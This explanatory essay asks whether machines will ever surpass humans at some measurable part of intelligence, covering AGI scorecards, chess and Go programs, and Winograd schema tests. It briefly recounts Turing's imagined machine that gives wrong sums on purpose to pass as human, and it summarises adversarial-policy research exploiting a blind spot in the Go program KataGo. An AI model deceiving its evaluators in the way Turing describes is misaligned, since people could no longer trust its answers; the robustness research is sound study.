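# Is there a measurable part of intelligence in which machines will never surpass humans?

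## What counts as a measurable ability, a machine and a human baseline

Since the first electronic computers, people have claimed that no machine would ever match humans at certain mental abilities, including chess, common sense, creativity and mathematical insight. Some of these claims have failed and others are still in dispute. Their defenders have argued from everyday experience, from the record of past machines and, in a few cases, from mathematical proof. A *limit claim* is a claim that no machine will ever match or surpass humans at a named ability. The question is whether any limit claim about a measurable part of intelligence is true.

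The answer depends on how we define "measurable", "part", "machine", "surpass" and "never". Mental arithmetic is a good test case for these definitions because hardly anyone thinks humans are still better at it than machines.

A measure is a procedure that scores humans and machines by the same rule, and the same answer can score well under one rule and badly under another. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing, includes an imaginary exchange in which someone asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621. The right answer is 105721, so an arithmetic test would count the reply as wrong. But the exchange is part of Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a human in typed conversation, and there the error could help. It is presumably deliberate. Turing explains later in the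 paper that such a machine would make mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

A "part" of intelligence could be as broad as mathematics or as narrow as multiplying two-digit numbers quickly. The size matters because the answer is yes if there is even one part in which machines never surpass humans. A machine that beats people at 99 out of 100 tests still leaves the question open if the remaining test is a fair test of intelligence.

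The result of a comparison also depends on what counts as the machine. A pocket calculator beats any human at long division. A chatbot without a calculator may not, but the same chatbot with one will. The software around a model during a test, its *harness*, sets what the model can remember, see and do, so it can change the result. Turing first excluded "men born in the usual manner" from the machines in his game, then allowed only digital computers. He asked whether some imaginable computer would do well, a much wider question than whether any existing one did.

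The *human baseline* is the person or group a machine must outperform to "surpass" humans. For arithmetic, it could be an average adult, a champion mental calculator or a roomful of accountants, and each would set a different standard. It could also be humans with calculators, whom a machine can at best roughly match.

"Never" is a much stronger claim than "not yet" or "not this century". A single success would refute it, but even decades of failure can't establish it, because someone may later build a better machine. Establishing it would take an argument that covers every machine anyone could build, which is why some defenders of the claim have turned to mathematics.

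### Turing machines and language models

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, which Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of squares as long as the job requires, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. The table determines what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the symbol under the head and the machine's current state. In long addition, for example, the head works through the digits from right to left, and the state records whether to carry a one. In the 1950 paper, Turing stressed that a single digital computer, with enough storage and speed and the right program, can mimic any other machine that moves in distinct steps. So one general computer can represent all such machines when we ask what is possible at all.

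The Church-Turing thesis, named partly after the American logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea, though the standard attempts to make it exact have all picked out the same class of procedures. The thesis does not imply that everything a brain does is rule-following of this kind. It also does not limit how long the machine will take. A problem can be solvable in principle but *intractable*, meaning that the time needed grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. Several limit claims start from one of these two gaps.

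The machines in most current comparisons are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, usually followed by further training. It runs on an ordinary digital computer, so a Turing machine could in principle do whatever it does. But an LLM learns addition from examples instead of being programmed to add, so it can get a sum wrong even though the chip it runs on does billions of sums correctly every second.

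### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll scorecard

Psychologists split intelligence into parts by giving many tests to many people and using factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. When scores on a group of tests move together, they infer a common ability behind them. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after three psychologists, combines over a century of such work in three layers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes these as a general intelligence factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard list has 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch. Knowing how to do mental arithmetic belongs to quantitative knowledge, while doing simple sums fast is a narrow ability called "number facility", which belongs to processing speed.

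Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned this model into an examination for machines. One of the 33 authors is Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped put the CHC model together. By artificial general intelligence (AGI) they mean an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They leave out physical abilities such as movement and touch, and give each of ten broad abilities a tenth of the total. They then scored two LLMs from the company OpenAI:

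| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

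Mental arithmetic is worth three percentage points in this scheme, two for accuracy and one for speed. One accuracy point is for evaluating expressions with numbers of up to five digits and the other is for solving simple word problems, both without calculators or other tools. A score above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is enough for both, provided the model has not just memorised the answers. To earn the speed point, the model has to do short calculations such as 9 × 10 × 11 at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, including any time it spends "thinking". GPT-4 already had all three points.

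The scorecard's maximum score represents the level of a highly proficient adult, so it can show that a machine has reached that level but not how far the machine has surpassed it. A machine that scored 100% might still be behind the best humans.

Both scores are zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from one day to the next, such as a grocery list or the plot of a film. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers work around this gap by having models hold enormous amounts of text in working memory at once, which takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

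In August 2026, the web page that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the scorecard still listed only GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). Adam Khoja, a co-author of the scorecard, forecasts a 50% chance of a score of 95 or more by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*).

The total also depends on how the scores for each ability are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets strong abilities hide a complete failure in another. It instead combines the results of a range of averages, from the plain one to versions in which a single zero makes the total zero. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (the figure the critique works from) to about 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They call the total a convenience that could mislead, and recommend reporting the whole profile of abilities.

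A human test may also not measure the same thing in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as an open question that validation on humans cannot answer. The CHC abilities come from patterns in how people differ from one another, and LLMs may differ from one another in other ways. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that ranking language models by their scores on human psychological questionnaires did not reproduce their ranking by behaviour on matching tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

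This seems less damaging to claims about machines' limits than it sounds. If people can do a task and no machine can, there is a gap, whatever the task measures inside the machine. The problem arises when someone concludes from a test result that machines have or lack the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Which humans

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, drew up their own list of ten cognitive faculties, and they are more explicit about the people in the comparison. Under their protocol, testers give the same tasks to machines and to a demographically representative sample of adults, using held-out tests (items kept secret so that no system can have trained on them). They then locate the machine's result in the distribution of human results. The framework did not come with a full set of tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in *Measuring progress toward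 AGI* together with a public competition to build them.

A representative sample is an easier bar than the well-educated adult of the CHC scorecard, and the scorecard itself sets different bars for different tests. Its speed tests use the average well-educated adult. Its pattern-completion puzzles give full marks only at or above the 90th percentile of a human population. In school subjects, the bar is the top grade in American Advanced Placement exams, which often means the 80th percentile or better among those who sit them. A machine that ranked equally well against humans on two tests could therefore "reach human level" on one and miss it on the other.

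The best individual is a higher baseline than any of these, and is the natural one for chess or mathematics, where champions and prize-winners are easy to find. Groups are a higher baseline still. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. The claim that machines will never surpass humans in some ability is easier to defend when the baseline is a large organisation, but it is then as much about organisations as about minds.

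### One number for general intelligence

In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known attempt to define intelligence with a single formula for any agent, rather than a list of abilities. The formula covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, where an "environment" is anything in which an agent acts, observes what happens and collects rewards, with the total reward capped. The agent's score is the sum of the rewards it can expect in each environment, weighted by the environment's simplicity. Each extra bit in the length of the shortest program that produces an environment halves its weight. A high-scoring agent therefore does well across a huge range of environments, especially simple ones. A pocket calculator would score next to nothing, since an agent that only adds numbers would be rewarded in very few environments.

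This definition gives humans no special place. The highest possible score belongs to a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and Genewein and colleagues, Legg and Hutter among them, treat this "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. The score is no use as an actual test. Nobody can compute it exactly for a machine or a person, because no program can find the length of the shortest program in every case. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. And a single sum can't show whether humans still do better in some particular environment, since an agent could have a higher total than every human who ever lived and still score below a ten-year-old there.

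### Turing's list of disabilities

By 1950 limit claims were common enough for Turing to make a collection of them, sixteen in all. Some concern character: kindness, initiative, humour, knowing right from wrong. Some are about love and beauty. Others are closer to what psychologists test, such as learning from experience, using words properly and behaving in as many different ways as a person does. The list also has making mistakes, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing anything really new, which is a version of an objection by the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. (Turing dealt separately with an objection from mathematical logic.)

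He wrote that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly, and each did one narrow job and was useless for even a slightly different one. He compared this reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the machines' limitations to a lack of storage, since stores of even a thousand digits had been very rare until fairly recently.

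He was more careful about mistakes. A machine makes an error of functioning when a part breaks, and an error of conclusion when it works as designed but outputs something false. Any method that draws general conclusions from limited evidence must sometimes make errors of conclusion. An LLM that gets a sum wrong on working hardware has made one, which shows that machines can make mistakes.

Turing's diagnosis shows that the claims were badly supported, not that they were false. Much of the list also falls outside the question, since being beautiful is not a mental ability and nobody has a scoring rule for enjoying strawberries. Learning from experience does fit the question. It is close to long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero about seventy-five years after Turing wrote.

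### How many experts say "never"

Older polls sometimes offered "never" as an answer, and many respondents chose it. Organisers of a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose more than fifty years. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, a quarter chose "never" and about two thirds chose more than 25 years.

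Later surveys mostly ask for dates and probabilities, and the answers vary widely with the wording. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, the combined forecast was an even chance that machines would be able to do any *task* by 2047. The even-chance date for any *occupation* was 2116, although being able to do any task ought to mean being able to do any occupation.

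Probabilities are also easy to misread as predictions of "never". Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. The remaining 20% covers arrival after 2100 as well as no arrival at all. And since an AI can count as AGI without beating the best human at anything, the same expert could consistently believe that the best humans will always stay ahead in some ability.

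## Chess and Go

People once thought the best humans might always stay ahead of machines at chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. By 1965 no program was close, and the best-known attack on Simon's optimism appeared that year.

### What Dreyfus argued in 1965

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported that no program could yet play even amateur chess. One of the most publicised programs had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. He explained this by distinguishing "counting out", which is going through possible moves and replies one by one, from "zeroing in", which is noticing which part of the board deserves that effort.

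Dreyfus's example is a player thinking aloud, who notices that an enemy rook is undefended and then works out how to win it. Only working out how to win the rook is counting out. Dreyfus argued that the player can't have found the rook by checking every piece in turn, since Simon and his colleagues themselves estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions per move. He also doubted that the player had counted quickly and unconsciously, because an unconscious mind that could count that well would have no reason to stop at the rook and leave the rest to slow conscious thought.

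Dreyfus argued that computers could only count out, meaning check lines of play one by one, and in chess the number of lines grows exponentially with the number of moves considered. A program therefore has to discard most lines by rules of thumb, and it may discard the winning one. Dreyfus also thought these rules were circular. Whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including whether other pieces are in danger. People define "danger" only as precisely as the decision requires. A program would need either a crude definition, which would make it play badly, or a complete one, which would refer back to itself endlessly.

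He wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". On the next page, though, he called this "only a practical objection" for chess, because a computer could in principle calculate a finite game to the end. He also acknowledged that only experiment could show how far faster machines and cleverer programs would get, but he suspected that the limit was near.

Critics soon dropped Dreyfus's qualifications. In a 1968 draft reproduced in The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert mocked Dreyfus's explanation of why machines "cannot" play chess. By 1997 the press was reporting that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old, a claim that Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, trace to his report of that one lost game. (Dreyfus himself lost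 to a program at MIT in 1967.) They also describe a 1997 television appearance in which he said he had held from the beginning that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. The 1965 text supports him on what was possible in principle, but his pessimism about what computers would do in practice turned out to be wrong.

### Hofstadter's prediction and the forecasts for Go

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a different mistake in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought a program might one day beat anyone at chess, but speculated that it would have to be generally intelligent, and as temperamental as a person. If someone asked it for a game, it might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry.

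The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, considered Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could beat almost anyone, yet it could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Hofstadter later responded, in a quote in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, that Deep Blue plays very good chess, but "so what?", since we learn nothing from its victory about how people play. That is a reasonable complaint if the aim is to understand the mind, but it doesn't make chess an ability that machines lack.

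Go then became the favourite example. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board to surround territory. A player typically has around 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess. An unfinished game is also much harder to score. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead, but Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive.

*Two-player games* (Hsu, 2018) lists forecasts that researchers made in 1990 of how well programs would play by 2000. They expected world-champion strength in chess and amateur strength in full-board Go, which was about right. In August 1998 a leading Go program, The Many Faces of Go, lost to a strong human amateur despite receiving 29 free stones (*Two Representative Computer Go Games*). A Taiwanese foundation offered over US$1 million for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a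 handicap. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, nobody had won the prize when the sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament, and programs had won only the smaller prizes for games with 11 or more free stones.

Longer-range guesses were worse. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. David Levy, a chess master with a good record of forecasts about computer games, writes in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that he long expected Go programs to reach world-champion strength around 2035; they reached it in 2017.

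### How Deep Blue won by searching

Deep Blue lost its first match against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch on 11 May 1997. In *Mind over Machine* (2007), Hoekenga begins her account of what the machine taught people about chess with that date.

Its basic method was the "counting out" that Dreyfus had described. For each legal move, it considered the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps. It then scored each resulting position and chose the move that led to the best score it could force. Engineers had written the scoring function by hand with advice from grandmasters, and the function gave credit for such things as extra pieces and a safe king. The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) puts its top speed at 330 million positions per second.

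Speed alone was not enough, because the number of positions multiplies with every step. If there are roughly 35 legal moves at each step, looking six steps ahead produces 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions, which Deep Blue could score in about six seconds. Looking twelve steps ahead would take it over three hundred years.

A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of positions the program must examine. Suppose the program has found a decent move and is examining another. As soon as it finds one reply that makes the second move worse than the first, it can drop the second move without looking at any other replies. The program still chooses the same move as a full search to the same depth. If it examines the best moves first, the number of positions falls to roughly its square root, so searching twelve steps ahead takes about as much work as searching six did before.

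Dreyfus wrote that every known way of cutting down the search either excluded some good moves or risked exponential growth. Alpha-beta pruning excludes no good moves. The growth is still exponential, but slow enough that a fast machine could search further ahead than Kasparov before the growth became a problem. The program only had to search far enough ahead for a fairly crude score to be a good guide, which didn't require solving chess.

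Martin and Williams think this story leaves out the 700,000 games by strong players that Deep Blue had stored. When a position from one of these games came up, Deep Blue gave a bonus to moves that had worked well, and sometimes it played such a move without searching. They see this as a way of using human know-how that nobody had put into rules. They are right that Dreyfus had not considered it, but it probably explains only a small part of the victory. Most games leave known positions after the opening, and from then on Deep Blue had to rely on search.

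### How AlphaGo learned what to look at

The same approach failed at Go because nobody could write a good scoring function. Programmers made progress with Monte Carlo tree search, which doesn't need one. The program plays many partly random games from a position to the end, counts how often each side wins, and plays more games from the moves that are doing well. Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone, which used this method, won its first tournament in 2006, according to the blog Isegoria. Programs of this type eventually reached strong amateur level.

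Few people expected the next step to involve anything like intuition. ChessBase's *Forget chess* predicted that brute force would master Go well before anyone simulated human pattern recognition. In February 2015, a member of a Go forum dismissed a neural network that could predict 55% of professionals' moves. He wrote in the thread *Go and AI* (2015) that it played moves with the right shape but didn't "read" ahead, as one would expect of a neural network.

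Eight months later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion. It combined two kinds of neural network with tree search. A *policy network*, which learned from games by strong human players and then by playing against itself, gave each legal move a probability of being worth playing. A *value network* estimated from the board alone which side would win. To choose a move, the program repeated these steps many thousands of times:

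1. Start from the current position and follow a line of play, preferring moves that the policy network rates highly or that have done well so far, with some extra weight for moves it has rarely tried.
2. On reaching a new position, estimate the chance of winning from there. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game.
3. Use that estimate to update the record of every move along the line.

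It then played the move that it had explored most often.

DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the human games and the fast simulations. It began with random play and learned only by playing against itself. Its network learned from each game to predict which moves the search had preferred and who had won. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. In late 2017 DeepMind applied the same method to chess, under the name AlphaZero. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

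The table gives the main results, with AlphaGo's games against people as in Wikipedia's *Computer Go*.

| Year | Winner | Loser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 3½–2½ |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, a leading professional | 4–1 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | 3–0 |
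| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | The version that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Master, a 2017 version | 89–11 |

### What a rating gap means

Matches against champions are short, so players usually compare strength by Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the gap between two ratings matters. If one player is *d* points ahead, that player's expected score per game is

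1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858, a gap of 327. Dividing by 400 gives about 0.82, ten to the power of −0.82 is about 0.15, and 1/1.15 is about 0.87. AlphaGo Zero should therefore score about 87 points in 100 games, and it actually scored 89.

The gap between people and machines is larger. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating, the highest any human has reached, is 2,882. The best programs have ratings of around 3,600 on the lists that rate them against each other. A gap of about 720 points gives the human an expected score of 0.016 per game, equivalent to about three draws and 97 losses in 100 games. This estimate is rough because the two ratings come from separate pools of players, and top programs almost never play rated games against people. But the ratings would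 have to be wrong by hundreds of points for the contest to be close.

### Was Dreyfus wrong about intuition?

He underestimated search in chess. He had thought that programs that search large numbers of positions and score them with hand-written rules were near their limit, but Deep Blue beat the world champion using this method.

Go supports Dreyfus better than chess does. He had said that strong play needs both zeroing in on promising moves and counting out the alternatives. Decades of search with hand-written rules produced mediocre Go players, and programs caught up with professionals only when they had something that did the job of zeroing in. The clearest example is the policy network, which takes in the whole board at once and picks out a few promising moves without trying any of them. Nobody wrote its knowledge down as rules. AlphaGo Zero fits Dreyfus's description well. Without search,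 its network was rated 3,055, just below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, and search added over 2,000 points.

Dreyfus was wrong to think that digital computers could not make this kind of judgement. He expected it to require "non-digital automata", machines that did not yet exist. But a neural network runs on ordinary digital chips as a long series of multiplications and additions. A person could write down every one of those operations and still be unable to put into words the skill at Go that they produce. Dreyfus had good reasons to doubt that experts could put their skill into rules, but programmers turned out not to need the rules, because a machine could learn the skill from games.

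A defender could reply that the network only stores the results of search, since it learned from the search's own choices. This reply has some merit, because in 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play fast online chess at grandmaster level, without looking ahead, by having it imitate Stockfish's evaluations. But human players also acquire their intuition partly through years of working out variations, and where a judgement came from doesn't change how well it works during a game.

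A more serious reply is that the rules of a board game settle in advance what can matter. Dreyfus made this point himself by contrasting board games with horse racing, where the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner and nobody can list every such fact beforehand. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he connected the human sense of what is relevant with having a body, an argument that success at Go does not refute.

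### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

Lee Sedol won one game against AlphaGo in 2016, after playing an unexpected move that the program misjudged. For some years, his win looked like the last time a person would beat a top program in an even game. Then Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available program much stronger than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo.

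"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" (2023) reports that a program trained to attack the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of games against it at settings judged superhuman, even though human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Giving KataGo more time to search lowered the attacker's win rate but did not remove the weakness.

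Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned its method. He then beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games on an online server, without computer help during play. The same method worked against other top programs.

Attempts to fix the problem have had limited success. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, each time training a new attacker against the defended program:

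| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions that contain the trick | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| Replacing the network with one of a different design | 78% |

Some of the defences did stop the original attack. Most of the successful new ones were still variations on the ring.

Dreyfus had predicted something like this. He argued that a program that ignores most lines of play will sometimes ignore the one that beats it, so there would always be games that people could win. KataGo loses in much this way, although it misses the danger because of a learned misjudgement rather than a hand-written rule.

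Machines have clearly surpassed humans at Go if "surpass" means scoring better against the opponents one normally meets. If it means being unbeatable, they haven't, but no human champion has been unbeatable either. Single ratings can't capture this difference. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs who don't know the trick, so no set of ratings could rank all three correctly. The first meaning is the sensible one for a claim that machines will never surpass humans at Go, and under that meaning the claim has failed.

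Still, losing 14 out of 15 games to one trick is strange for a champion. A human professional would probably work out what was happening after two or three defeats. KataGo can't, because its network doesn't change between games and updating it takes more training. Pelrine's wins also depended partly on a machine, since he learned the trick from a program that had found it by playing a vast number of games.

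"Unbeatable" is a realistic standard for a game that has been solved. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, and their program can no longer lose. Nobody has solved chess or full-board Go.

### Do human-machine teams still help?

Dreyfus suggested in 1965 that a chess player who could zero in on an area and have a machine count out the moves would be "a formidable opponent". This was true for a while. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. They used three ordinary computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of either partner. As late as 2014, teams did somewhat better than programs alone in a similar event.

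Humans working with chess programs now seem to have little or no advantage over the programs alone. The best evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. Nearly all games at the top level end in draws, whereas if human judgement still added much, the best players should regularly beat opponents who simply copy the computer's choice. This isn't conclusive, because chess may be a draw whenever both sides play well enough, so a team could be better and still not win. A large match between a current program and the same program with a human partner, on equal hardware, would be a better test, but nobody seems to have organised one.

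### Are there any games left?

The best humans no longer seem to beat the best programs at any widely played board game in which nothing is hidden from either player. Omar Syed designed Arimaa, published in 2002, to be a game that humans would still win against computers. It uses a chess set but gives each player thousands of possible turns. A program by David Wu, who later created KataGo, beat the game's top human players in 2015.

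Programs have beaten leading professionals at poker even though opponents' cards are hidden, winning at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017 and at the six-player game in 2019. It is less clear whether programs are better than people at bridge. In 2022 a program called NooK outscored eight world champions, but the contest left out the bidding, in which partners exchange information about their cards. Many players consider bidding the harder half of the game.

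The best humans may also still be ahead in games that involve negotiation or fast action. Meta's program Cicero played the board game Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances in conversation, and finished in the top 10% of regular participants in an online league in 2022. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players of the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Both results are well short of consistently beating the best humans. But both companies moved on to other projects soon afterwards, so there may only be no machine champion because nobody has tried very hard since.

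## Common sense and unspoken know-how

One of the oldest arguments for a limit on machine intelligence is that people can't give a machine knowledge they can't state. A programmer can write down the few rules of a board game, but nobody has done this for what people know about the everyday world, and some of that knowledge is hard to put into words at all. Defenders of the argument have applied it to language, then to common sense in general, and then to skills of the hand and body.

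### The box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation in the 1950s and became its best-known critic. His paper *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) contains a very short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy.

In the sentence "The box was in the pen," "pen" could mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and anyone who knows English picks the enclosure at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

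Grammar doesn't help, because "pen" is a noun either way. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a program could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel thought this worked only for a reader who already understood the text. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". Both sentences use the same words, so a program that links "inkstand" with writing would choose the writing tool both times and get the second sentence wrong. The meaning depends on size. A toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen but small enough to fit inside a playpen, and this information isn't in the story.

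Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why they couldn't just give the machine such facts. He replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

This is the weakest part of his argument. A program can work out all those facts from the number eight and a rule for comparing numbers, and Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might make such inferences. He argued more convincingly that nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to make the right inference at the right time. A reader of John's story has to think about the sizes of things, not their colour or price, even though the story doesn't give their sizes.

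But the lack of a proposal in 1960 doesn't show that no program is imaginable. Bar-Hillel wavered between the two claims. He wrote that high-quality automatic translation was out of the question "for the foreseeable future", but also that a few percent of the work would stay out of reach of "every conceivable effort". Bar-Hillel (1962) was quite certain that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

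Today's LLMs correctly interpret the sentence about the box in the pen. This is poor evidence by itself, because writers on machine translation have discussed the sentence for over sixty years and the answer was probably in an LLM's training data. A proper test needs many such sentences and scores for both people and machines.

### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of this kind in 2010. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), written partly by people who helped build the test, covers its history. The best-known item asks what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The answer is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", the answer is the suitcase.

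Such a pair is called a *Winograd schema*, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. The two sentences differ by a word or two, and the change reverses the answer. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a crude rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right half the time on average, no better than guessing.

The writers also tried to exclude items with easier clues. They ruled out a pair about women who stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant, and another in which a racing car passes a school bus because it is going so "fast", since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Good items were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has fewer than 300 sentences.

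The human baseline comes from an experiment by David Bender, described in *Experience and Prediction* (2023). He gave the items to 407 adults fluent in English, who took about 15 seconds per item and averaged 92% correct. On some items they averaged only 45%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that those items were flawed.

Machines did badly at first. Six programs entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun questions taken mostly from published writing. Scores rose quickly once researchers began using language models already trained on large amounts of text. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi et al., 2019) reported a machine score within about two points of the human score on the original items. It also introduced a much larger set of about 44,000 new items, filtered to remove clues that a machine could exploit.

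| Year | Machine | Items | Machine score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Kocijan's language model | 273 original sentences | 72.5% | 92% |
| Nov 2019 | Sakaguchi's language model | 273 original sentences | 90.1% | 92% |
| 2019 | Sakaguchi's language model | WinoGrande | 79.1% | 94% |
| 2022 | Google's ST-MoE | WinoGrande | 96.1% | 94% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | WinoGrande | 87.5% | 94% |

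GPT-4 scored lower than the older Google model because it was given only a few examples before answering, while Google had trained its model on thousands of WinoGrande's practice items. A machine had matched people at this task by 2022 at the latest, twelve years after Levesque proposed the test.

### Did the machines use shortcuts?

Several researchers warned early on that a machine might pass the challenge without having common sense. Douglas Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no progress on understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could solve it with enough resources. Vid Kocijan built the first system that did much better than chance while he was a graduate student.

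Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 original sentences could be solved from common word associations. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so a program can choose the roof without knowing anything about storms. But these sentences are only about 14% of the set, so a program that solved all of them and guessed the rest would score about 57%, far below 90%.

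Another possibility is that the models had seen the answers. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58% of the original items, which makes high scores on them hard to trust. This is less of a problem for WinoGrande, because its creators have kept the test answers private.

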